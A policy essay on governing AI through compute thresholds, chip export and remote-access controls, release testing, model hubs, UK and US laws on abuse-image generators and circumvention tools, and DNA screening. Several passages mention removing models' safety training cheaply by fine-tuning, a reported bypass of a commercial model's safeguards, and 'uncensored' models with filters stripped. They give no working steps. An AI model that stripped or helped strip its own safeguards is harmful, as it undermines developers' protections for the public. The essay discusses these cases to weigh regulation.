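Officials can measure computing power by counting chips and looking up how many operations each performs per second, but they have no comparable unit for a researcher's talent. Few companies make advanced chips. In early 2024, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU designs, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the advanced chips, and TSMC depended on machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build. A rule that binds these companies therefore affects nearly everyone who trains a large model.

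A finished model is much harder to track because people can copy it and run it on a few machines anywhere. Sastry and colleagues therefore conclude that rules on use alone would not prevent the worst harms and that governments also need to watch training. They accept that compute rules do little about small-scale use once weights are public, and their first recommended safeguard is to exempt small-scale computing altogether. The 19 authors, five of whom worked at OpenAI, disagreed about which of the policies they describe would be desirable.

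### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold places extra legal duties on developers whose training runs use more than a set amount of computing power. In the European Union, the developer estimates the training compute from the planned size of the model and the amount of data. If the total will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission. Unless the developer successfully contests the presumption, it must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model and its hardware from theft, and report serious incidents.

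The United States had a similar arrangement under Executive Order 14110 of 2023, with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies had to tell the government about their planned training runs, how they protected the weights, and the results of their attempts to make the model misbehave. Ansari lists the order as revoked, the European threshold as in force, and British practice as comparable but not based on statute.

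*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends this approach on the grounds that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can only test a model's capabilities once it exists. A cloud company can confirm the figure from its own records without seeing the model. Models that use more compute also cost more to train, so a high threshold mainly affects organisations that can afford to comply.

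### Export controls on chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Exporters check whether the type of chip, the destination and the buyer mean they need a licence, and if so, they apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. BIS can also put a company on its Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may send it. On 23 November 2026 it listed Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, along with six other Southeast Asian firms.

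American policy has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covered some model weights, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In December the government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the government had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

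The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on weights, and requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Officials think buyers in these countries are unusually likely to pass chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports each month who received which chips, and how many. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), chips sent to the United Arab Emirates also need licences, unless the transaction involves only preapproved organisations.

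The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule as an interim final rule, so it already applies while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027. The rule also controls computing power that customers rent without receiving a chip.

### Customer checks on rented computing power

A developer does not have to import chips if it rents them in a foreign data centre. A know-your-customer rule addresses this by requiring suppliers of computing power to verify who their customers are, much as banks must. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for the US government to require such checks from companies that supply computing power for advanced AI. In a later version, cloud companies would also keep records, verify what customers tell them, and help enforce the rules.

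The November rule applies customer checks to a narrower problem: Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips appeared to be free to rent them in Southeast Asia. A rule of October 2023 had banned exports to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it did not expressly mention rented computing. As exports to China became harder, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of importers of the chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

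Under the new rule, an exporter first checks whether the chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Russia and Iran. BIS expects the exporter to obtain the data centre's records of its checks on who directly or indirectly owns its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the doubt before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the computing power provided to those companies will exceed the limit, the exporter needs a licence, and BIS decides each application individually.

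A data centre that starts serving such customers above the limit after the chips are delivered also needs a licence, even if it took no part in importing them. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get one. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

The limit is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a measure BIS uses for chips. That equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the useful speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so they would take just over a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Renting them for that year at $3 per chip-hour would cost about $20 million. WilmerHale's *US Government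 Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit low, since the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

The rule adds together the computing power of data centres that share work. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) therefore advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest.

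BIS may not have the legal authority for all of this. It had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the supplier sent the user no goods, software or technology. It had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought the existing statute was not enough. BIS now claims that its rules have covered some of these rentals since 2023. According to WilmerHale, the existing requirement applies, for example, when a restricted company buys the chips or uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* interprets BIS's claim as covering rentals in general. Nvidia had already told data-centre operators in November that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*.

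BIS supported the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, which would add remote access to the activities that the Commerce Department can control under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The bill covers a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*, and it went to the Senate banking committee. It had not become law by mid-November. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

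Congress might act sooner through the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that leaders of both parties in the House wanted the bill to include chip restrictions. Under one proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, Chinese customers could neither buy the most advanced chips nor use them remotely, and the ban would have no end date.

### Checks built into chips

Paper records cannot show whether a chip is still where the buyer said it would be. A chip could help to prove its location if it contained a secret key that nobody could copy. A trusted server would send the chip a random number, the chip would sign the number with its key and return it, and the server would time the exchange. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly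 to a server in Singapore cannot be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away. A slow reply is inconclusive, because ordinary network delays could explain it.

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require location checks on controlled chips. In late November 2026 lawmakers were still discussing whether to add parts of it to the defence bill. Nvidia had meanwhile announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to verify where its chips were.

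A location check does not show what a chip is doing. Gomes supports more ambitious devices that would record training runs and limit large jobs the chip could not verify. Sastry and colleagues discuss limiting how many chips can connect at high speed and requiring several parties to approve a risky run, but caution that some such ideas still need fundamental research. Chips already in use lack these features, so new requirements would take years to cover most of the world's computing power. If chips could block unapproved work, whoever controls the approvals would also have power over every developer who depends on those chips.

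### What small developers notice

Most university groups and hobbyists in Europe or the United States would not have to file reports, hire lawyers or ask permission under any of these rules, because they use too little computing power. The typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey had four GPUs. Even four H100s running without a break would take about 200 years to reach the European threshold. Fine-tuning s1 took about one two-millionth of the computing power needed to reach it.

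This freedom is the main advantage of high thresholds, but it also means that officials who receive a company's notification about a large model will not be notified when a hobbyist removes the model's refusals after the company publishes it.

Export controls can affect much smaller users. The licence requirement for the five countries depends on the type of chip and its destination, regardless of what the buyer wants it for. If a Brazilian university orders one server with eight H100s, its supplier would therefore seem to need a licence, unless one of the remaining exceptions applies. The university could avoid waiting for a licence by renting from a cloud company that has its own chips. However, a study that Gomes cites found that only 30 countries had public cloud data centres with GPUs, so many researchers would have to rent abroad.

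A Chinese university renting eight chips would be far below the limit in the November rule. But the limit applies to the total a data centre provides to all restricted customers, so a cloud company might refuse small Chinese customers to avoid adding up their use. The Remote Access Security Act sets no minimum amount of computing power, so its effect on foreign students and hobbyists would depend on the regulations the Commerce Department wrote under it.

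### What a count of operations leaves out

The training compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time. Suppose a government sets a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP because it is worried about what models trained with that much compute can do. If the compute needed for the same capability falls threefold each year, a developer can match those models with 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP two years later. If it falls tenfold each year, 10²³ FLOP will be enough by then. The threshold will still identify the largest training runs, but it will no longer cover every model with the capability that worried the government.

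Fine-tuning poses a different problem because it can greatly change what a model does while adding little to the total compute. Heim and Koessler say it usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and up to 14% in the largest ordinary case they know of. They would leave fine-tuning out of the count, since other developers may adapt the same model many times and the total would hardly change. The preamble to the AI Act suggests including it, along with the compute used to generate artificial training data.

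The total computing power used to train a model is an even poorer guide to whether it still refuses harmful requests. Gomes cites an experiment in which Xiangyu Qi and colleagues weakened a commercial model's safety training with ten examples for less than 20 cents.

Training compute also excludes the computation a model does when someone uses it. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 32 billion parameters uses about 6 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning, and 100 attempts at the same problem use about 6 × 10¹⁶. These attempts may solve a problem that one short answer would not, but the model's training compute stays the same. Ansari suggests that this extra computation might let a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP do something that would otherwise require 10²⁶. These figures are illustrative, since the benefit varies greatly by task.

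When training takes place at many sites, regulators need someone who knows how much computing was used in total. A company that uses several of its own data centres can add this up. If volunteers contribute machines, each participant sees only part of the job, and there may be no cloud company with records of the rest. The Templar network has already run at three times the level in the November rule. Such networks remain far behind the largest companies, so for now the problem affects low thresholds much more than high ones.

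### The dispute over thresholds as a filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are shortsighted. In Ansari's summary, she considers the link between training compute and risk unstable, since more compute does not always make a model riskier, and objects that thresholds ignore what people can gain from a model after training. Hooker also warned that thresholds could soon become obsolete.

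Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but say that Hooker overlooks the purpose of compute thresholds. They want regulators to use a threshold only as an initial filter, to identify models that deserve a closer look. Tests of the model and an assessment of its risks would then determine which protective measures it needs. If a government required precautions before the results were available, the developer should be able to drop any that proved unnecessary. The European law and the former American order mostly worked this way, so they think Hooker also misdescribes the existing rules.

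Heim and Koessler's reply deals well with harmless models above the threshold. A developer loses some time and money on tests, and regulators learn that the model needs no further restrictions. The reply is less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody examines them more closely. Heim and Koessler expect other laws to deal with some of these, such as rules for AI in particular industries. Such rules would cover a medical product, but probably not a malicious hacker's private model.

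Hooker's criticism would be decisive if a government treated every model below the threshold as safe. It is a weaker argument for having no threshold, because the tests that would measure danger better are expensive and cannot warn anyone before training begins. Heim and Koessler suggest adding other measures, such as capability test results and the number of users. These would help identify models that have become powerful or popular with modest training compute, although regulators could not count the users of an open-weight model that people run on their own machines.

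Critics and defenders also need to say whether a threshold should be raised or lowered. Better training methods are a reason to lower it, because capable models come to need less compute, but also to raise it, because more small developers exceed it and supervision becomes more expensive. Heim and Koessler would also raise it if experience showed that the models above it posed little danger, and they note that the right level depends on how well society can withstand an attack.

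### What lower thresholds would reach

Officials have no register they could use to count the small developers that a lower threshold would affect, but the projects described so far give a rough idea. The times in the table assume four H100s running continuously. BLOOM's training compute is an estimate based on its 176 billion parameters and about 366 billion tokens.

| Threshold | Time on four H100s | Projects that would newly exceed it |
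|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 200 years | None of the academic or volunteer projects |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 20 years | Evo 2, the DNA model (2.2 × 10²⁴) |
| 10²³ FLOP | 2 years | BLOOM, from the BigScience collective (4 × 10²³) |
| 10²² FLOP | 10 weeks | INTELLECT-1 (6 × 10²²); each of the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* (2.3 × 10²²) |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | Under 2 hours | nanochat (about 3 × 10¹⁹) |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 10 minutes | The fine-tuning of s1 (5 × 10¹⁸) |

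A threshold a thousand times lower than the European one would still not cover most university groups. The few academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey who trained models from scratch kept them under a billion parameters, and training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes less than 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The groups covered by a threshold of 10²² or 10²³ FLOP would mostly be start-ups, open collectives and unusually well-funded academic projects. Some of these groups have few staff, and two of their projects, *Deep Ignorance* and Evo 2, included work on safeguards.

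At these levels, a short notification might be reasonable. A government could ask developers who they are and what they are training without requiring the tests it expects from a large company. The European Commission already treats 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, a category with lighter duties than the one for models with systemic risk. MIRI has drafted an international agreement with much stricter limits on training, which would stop some projects rather than just identify them.

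Even a threshold of 10²² FLOP would miss the fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards. To cover a job the size of s1, the threshold would have to be about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a high-end gaming card can reach in an evening. That would cover most of the academics in the survey, because fine-tuning is one of their main uses of GPUs. If only a tenth of the roughly 6,600 repositories added to Hugging Face each day required a notification, officials would receive about 660 a day. Nearly all would concern harmless work, and people with criminal plans would be the least likely to send one.

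A rule on that scale would also be difficult to enforce without intruding into private life. Officials can inspect a cloud company's business records, but they would need access to the computer itself to find out whether someone has trained a model at home. Sastry and colleagues warn that compute governance could threaten personal privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power. They recommend imposing controls in advance only where the risks justify it, with legal safeguards for the people affected.

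Governments would probably need new legislation too. Lawyers already question whether the US Bureau of Industry and Security can control rented computing abroad, even though Congress has given it wide powers over exports. Requiring American hobbyists to register training on their own machines would have less to do with trade and would probably face stronger constitutional objections. The loss of privacy seems disproportionate as long as the evidence suggests that most small, adapted models add little to what people can already do.

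### How much warning large developers provide

High thresholds can still help with dangers from small developers if large companies usually encounter those dangers first. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown examined this possibility in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), which describes two effects of cheaper chips and better training methods. More people can afford to train a model with a given capability (the access effect). Each developer also gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect), so those with the most computing power can move further ahead.

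A small company may thus be able to train today's best model in a few years, by which time a large company will probably have something better. The time between the two depends on how much more the large company can spend and how fast the compute requirement falls:

delay in years = log(large budget ÷ small budget) ÷ log(yearly fall in compute)

If the large company can spend $210 million and the small one $210,000, the delay is the time the earlier table gives for a thousandfold fall in the compute required. If the compute required falls tenfold each year, the delay is three years. At the same rate, the delay is two years if the small developer has a hundredth of the large one's budget. The formula assumes that chip prices stay the same and that both developers have equally good methods.

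Governments could use the time before many others can train a similar model to test the first one, find out whether it helps people make weapons or break into computers, and prepare defences. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore want large developers to share information about their models and check them for new risks. Governments can prepare in this way only if the company notices the danger and tells someone. A computing power threshold that triggers a duty to test and report makes that more likely, even though it does not apply to the small developers who follow.

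The delay could be shorter than the formula implies if a small group discovers a much more efficient method itself, as in Byrnes's scenario. However, large companies might slow others down by keeping their best methods secret.

Small developers also do not have to train a capable model if someone publishes one. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by only a few months. A defender who expected to have three years before a small company could afford the training run might therefore have less than a year before anyone could download a comparable model.

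## Rules on release, hosting and use

Misusing a downloaded open-weight model takes very little computing power, so rules on chips and training runs hardly affect people who do it. Governments can instead place duties on people who publish, store or use models, run them for others, or build tools around them. They can also place duties on companies that sell what someone would need to carry out a physical attack.

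| Point of control | Who bears the duty | Could an independent developer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Whoever publishes the model | Simple tests, yes; expert tests of weapons or hacking ability, no |
| Staged or restricted access | Whoever publishes the model | Only in part, without staff to check applicants |
| Model hub | The hub | Yes, by following the hub's rules |
| Commercial hosting | The company that runs the model for customers | The duty applies only to someone who offers such a service |
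| Distribution of tools | Whoever makes or supplies the tool | Yes, if the law defines the forbidden purpose clearly |
| Harmful use | The user | Yes, by obeying the ordinary criminal law |
| DNA synthesis | Companies that make DNA to order | The developer has nothing to do |

### Testing a model before release

The cheapest useful test checks whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Suppose someone gives a model with 8 billion parameters 1,000 such requests before fine-tuning it and again afterwards. If each answer is 500 tokens long, the model generates a million tokens, which takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations. An H100 would need 40 seconds at the speed assumed for training. Generating text uses a chip less efficiently than training does, but even at a hundredth of that speed the test would take about 67 minutes and cost roughly $3. A hobbyist could afford to check whether fine-tuning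 had accidentally weakened the model's safeguards.

Testing for dangerous abilities is much harder. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss took a skilled team, the company's own training software and outside specialists in biology. A student can run a public multiple-choice test, but the score won't show whether a novice could use the model to make a weapon. A government laboratory could do the expert testing instead, so the developer would only have to send it the model.

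This is currently voluntary in the United States. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 invites companies to submit advanced models for a cybersecurity review up to 30 days before release. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would make access compulsory. Providers of "frontier" models would have to give the National Security Agency the weights, and the software needed to run them, at least 21 days before release. They would also have to enter the model in a public register. The government could not refuse permission or order changes, as the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out, so the agency would only give advice. The firm thought the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends.

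An independent developer could easily send the agency a file but might struggle to tell whether the law applied. The bill covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. It has no compute threshold and no exemption for individuals. A new federal board would develop the tests used to decide which abilities count. The words "could be modified" make sense for open-weight models, since anyone can retrain them, but they might also cover a fairly ordinary model that only a skilled team could make dangerous. The bill also does not define "provider". If a hobbyist who compresses a covered model counts as one, each compressed copy would need its own 21-day wait.

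A provider who broke the access rule would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, enough to ruin most individuals within a week. The Attorney General would first have to give the provider seven days to comply by withdrawing the model and giving the agency access. For an open-weight model, it is unclear under the bill whether deleting the download page would be enough, since other people would still have copies. An earlier, stricter Senate bill from 2025 would ban the release of a covered model, even as open source, unless the developer took part in federal testing, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

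Staged access, in which a developer lets trusted people use a model first, also favours institutions. Z.AI could ask security partners to examine GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, but someone working alone rarely has such contacts. Hugging Face lets uploaders approve each person who asks for a file, but an approved person can still share it, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. A hobbyist could also wait three weeks before publishing an adapter, but this would achieve little unless somebody tested the adapter in that time.

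### Export law and model weights

Under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, companies needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning counted towards that total. The rule also applied to weights that foreign companies trained on American-controlled chips. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), officials did not believe any existing model met these criteria. No independent developer could afford a training run of that size, so none was likely to need a licence.

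The export rule exempted published weights and any closed model trained with less compute than the largest published model, so each larger open release would have exempted more closed models. If one company had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, another could have exported a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ without a licence. People who privately adapted a published model could also export the result without a licence, as long as the extra training stayed within 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher. The controls on both American and foreign weights ended when the Trump administration cancelled the rule in November 2026, as Holland & Knight confirm.

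In the meantime, the Commerce Department had sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June 2026, telling it to get a licence before any foreign national used Mythos 5, its most capable model, or Fable 5, a version for the general public with extra safeguards. The requirement also covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody.

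Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* that officials acted after Amazon told them about a way around Fable's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process with clear technical grounds. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, which makes the decision hard for outsiders to assess.

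On 26 June the department let selected organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned the next day with additional safeguards, but Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The government never published the order in the Federal Register, its official journal.

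Lawyers questioned whether the department had the authority to do this. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied on a power over emerging technologies and on a rule against exports for foreign military intelligence. The article describes both the control on a model and the control on access to it as novel. A foreign customer who types a question into Fable receives an answer, but the weights stay on the company's servers. Reddie (2026) argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that export law was designed for goods, software and technical information that cross a border, so nobody has settled what counts as an export in this case.

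Whatever its legal basis, the order took effect quickly because every request to Fable passed through Anthropic's servers. A letter to Moonshot would not have stopped downloaded copies of Kimi K3 from working. American export rules also generally exempt publicly available software and technology. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at the right chokepoints. Just Security, a law and policy site, warns that controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads one, which would end open access and do little about domestic misuse.

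A government can control weights before publication if the developer is in its territory. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them related to AI, to its list of controlled exports. The proposal would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26. Exporters had to start registering immediately, while the ministry was still collecting comments. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the meaning of "export" is less clear for an AI model than for a metal ingot. If exporting includes posting weights on a website that foreigners can use, Beijing could decide whether Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models.

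### The dispute over early limits on open models

American officials considered restricting Chinese open models after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused the company of illegally acquiring Nvidia chips and improperly training its model on the output of American models. According to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta joined more than 230 other companies and organisations in a letter warning the government against broad restrictions on open models. Some signatories had a commercial interest in avoiding such restrictions. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that many people use to run open models.

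Groups not involved in the letter gave other reasons for keeping open models available. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* argues that a mixture of open and closed models helps defensive tools spread. Another Just Security article predicts that if the United States stopped developing open-weight models, universities, start-ups and governments elsewhere would build on Chinese ones. Both arguments concern a ban or an export control and are much weaker against testing. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* makes this distinction, calling a ban a terrible idea but saying that developers of open models should reduce foreseeable risks, just as developers of closed ones should.

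On 4 August the White House told American AI companies that its voluntary testing framework would not cover open-weight models, including those of their Chinese rivals, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times (*China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*). The government had not published the framework and might keep it private, so the exact terms of the exemption were unknown. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said at a conference that a regulatory system would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours.

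The exemption was a defeat for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had called for compulsory government reviews of both open and closed models. His company sells closed models, so a rule that slowed open competitors would help it. The argument for testing open models too is still strong, because their developers cannot add safeguards after publication. Government laboratories can test Chinese weights once they are public, but by then anyone can download them.

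The practical objection to Amodei's proposal is that an American review could delay American developers while Chinese ones publish freely. In a letter to the administration, the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) made a related complaint about existing policy, arguing that unpredictable federal interventions encourage businesses to choose Chinese open-weight models. Lawmakers were still under pressure in December, when the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked them to preserve access to open weights (Dille, 2026).

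It would be better to base exemptions from testing on a model's capabilities than on whether its weights are open. Exempting small or lightly modified models would spare independent developers the burden of testing with little loss of safety. Exempting every open-weight model also spares Moonshot, which can afford the tests and whose models give the government more reason for concern.

### What hubs and commercial hosts can remove

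Most people find open models through a hub, so deleting a file there should make it harder to get. *Deepfakes on Demand*, a 2025 study by Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, analysed the information accompanying models on Hugging Face and Civitai, a hub for image generators. It identified almost 35,000 downloadable models that people had adapted to create images of a particular real person, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded these models nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of the models, 96% depicted women, and many uploaders signalled that they intended them for making sexual images without the person's consent. Someone could make such a model from 20 photographs in 15 minutes on a high-end gaming graphics card.

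The study could not show how many harmful images people created, and it may have missed models with misleading descriptions. It does show that written rules achieve little without enforcement, since both hubs' terms of service already prohibited these models.

Civitai banned all models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from its payment processors. In July, the news site 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face. That is about a seventh of the Oxford count, though the two totals do not cover exactly the same files. The ban removed a large collection from the site where people could most easily search it, but a determined group kept thousands of the models in circulation. Other copies may remain on private disks or smaller sites, and neither count measures how many people stopped making deepfakes.

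A hub can automatically block exact copies of a deleted file by comparing digital fingerprints, but a slightly altered copy has a different fingerprint. Hubs could share lists of banned models and the accounts that repeatedly upload them, which would have helped in this case. Independent developers could comply with little effort. Their main risk is having a model removed by mistake, so they would need to know the reason and have a way to appeal.

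Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers have more control over how the models are used than hubs do. They can filter requests, keep records and close accounts even if the original developer cannot, and most are large enough to employ people for this work. Lawfare mentions a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. This would punish careful hosts as well as careless ones, and might encourage customers to run the same models privately, where no company would see abuse. A duty to monitor for serious misuse, regardless of where a model was developed, would avoid punishing careful hosts but might still encourage customers to run models privately.

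### The British offence and its testing defence

Some laws apply to individuals because of a tool's purpose, however little the tool cost to make. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply anything made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. This includes programs, electronic files and services, so it applies to a small adapter as well as a complete model. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Parallel offences cover tools that create fake intimate images, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on these offences.

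British law already prohibited child abuse images but not the AI models used to generate them. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders train ordinary image generators on abuse images or on the likeness of a particular child, and some sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and reports child abuse images, found a web page with links to models that imitated 128 named victims.

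The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) said the Act would take effect on 29 June, but in August the official text still listed the section on image generators as not in force.

Someone who releases a general image generator does not commit the offence merely because another person misuses it. A person who possesses or supplies a forbidden model has a defence if they did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect it. A hub that stores a user's upload commits no offence if it did not know what the file was and promptly removes it after finding out. The Act also applies to unregistered groups, including open collectives with no legal identity. When such a group commits the offence, a person who helps to manage it is also guilty if they consented to it or knowingly allowed it.

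Researchers who test safeguards may need to possess the same kinds of models as offenders. The government therefore proposed a legal defence for authorised testers, which the minister Lord Hanson introduced in the House of Lords in November 2025 (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Ministers can designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as authorised testers, according to the press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. This lets officials check who wants to do the testing, and why, before anyone handles a dangerous model.

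A company or a university is much more likely to get this permission than a student or a volunteer. An unauthorised researcher could still use the Act's general defence for acts meant to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but they would have to prove that purpose after prosecutors had charged them, and few people would accept that risk. The loss to research seems acceptable because models made to produce abuse images have almost no legitimate uses, and independent researchers can study many other safeguards without using such models.

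### Warner's ban on circumvention tools

A second bill by Senator Warner, the US Senate's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), concerns tools that defeat safeguards. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes it as a ban on "software designed to circumvent AI safety controls", but the bill's text is much narrower. It covers only models that generate realistic images or video, and only the controls that stop publicly released models from generating child sexual abuse images. The bill would not ban a program that removes a chatbot's refusal to write malware.

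Nobody could deliberately make, import or offer the public a product or service that met any of these tests:

- The maker primarily designed it to defeat such a control, and someone promotes it for that purpose.
- It has little other commercial or expressive use, and someone promotes it for that purpose.
- The supplier markets it, or knowingly lets a partner market it, for defeating the control.

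The wording of Warner's bill closely resembles that of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which bans tools for breaking copy protection. That law has exceptions for encryption research and security testing, but Warner's bill has no research exception. It distinguishes researchers from abusers only by what a tool is mainly for and how its supplier promotes it.

This works well against someone who advertises a filter remover to offenders, but badly for a researcher who publishes a similar program to let others measure how easily filters fail, because that program's purpose is also to remove the filter. A court could reduce the damages only if the researcher had no reason to believe that publishing the program was a violation. A developer whose control was defeated could also sue, so a company might use the law against a researcher who had exposed a weak product. An exception for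 good-faith testing, perhaps with a duty to tell the developer first, would reduce that danger. The bill stops courts from blocking speech that the First Amendment protects, but whether weights and code are protected speech is a separate question.

Modified models are another difficult case. Someone who uploads an "uncensored" image generator may have removed its filter to allow legal images of adults, but the same change may also remove the protection against child abuse images. A court would have to decide what the primary purpose was, and whether a model whose filter is already gone is a tool for removing filters. Prosecutors would face a similar argument under the British offence about what the uploader had adapted the model to do.

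### Screening orders for DNA

Checks on the physical steps of an attack can prevent harm whichever AI model the attacker used. Someone who wanted to build a virus from its published genetic sequence, for example, would normally have to order pieces of DNA. Many suppliers voluntarily check their customers and compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms. A law requiring these checks would create no paperwork for AI developers, and officials would not need to know who had downloaded a model.

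Current screening has serious gaps. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, a team led by Microsoft scientists used open-source AI design tools to rewrite the sequences of known toxins. Screening programs missed many of the new versions. After software makers updated them, the programs caught on average 97% of the designs most likely to work. The team did not make any toxins, so it could not confirm how many of the designs were dangerous.

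DNA suppliers screen orders voluntarily, so an attacker can look for one that doesn't. A 2024 US policy required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screened, but it didn't cover other customers, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it. Requiring every supplier to screen would be more effective, though buyers could still order from other countries or make DNA themselves with benchtop machines. Cyberattacks have no equivalent purchase to screen, because an attacker with a model and an internet connection doesn't need special materials.

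### Liability for modified models

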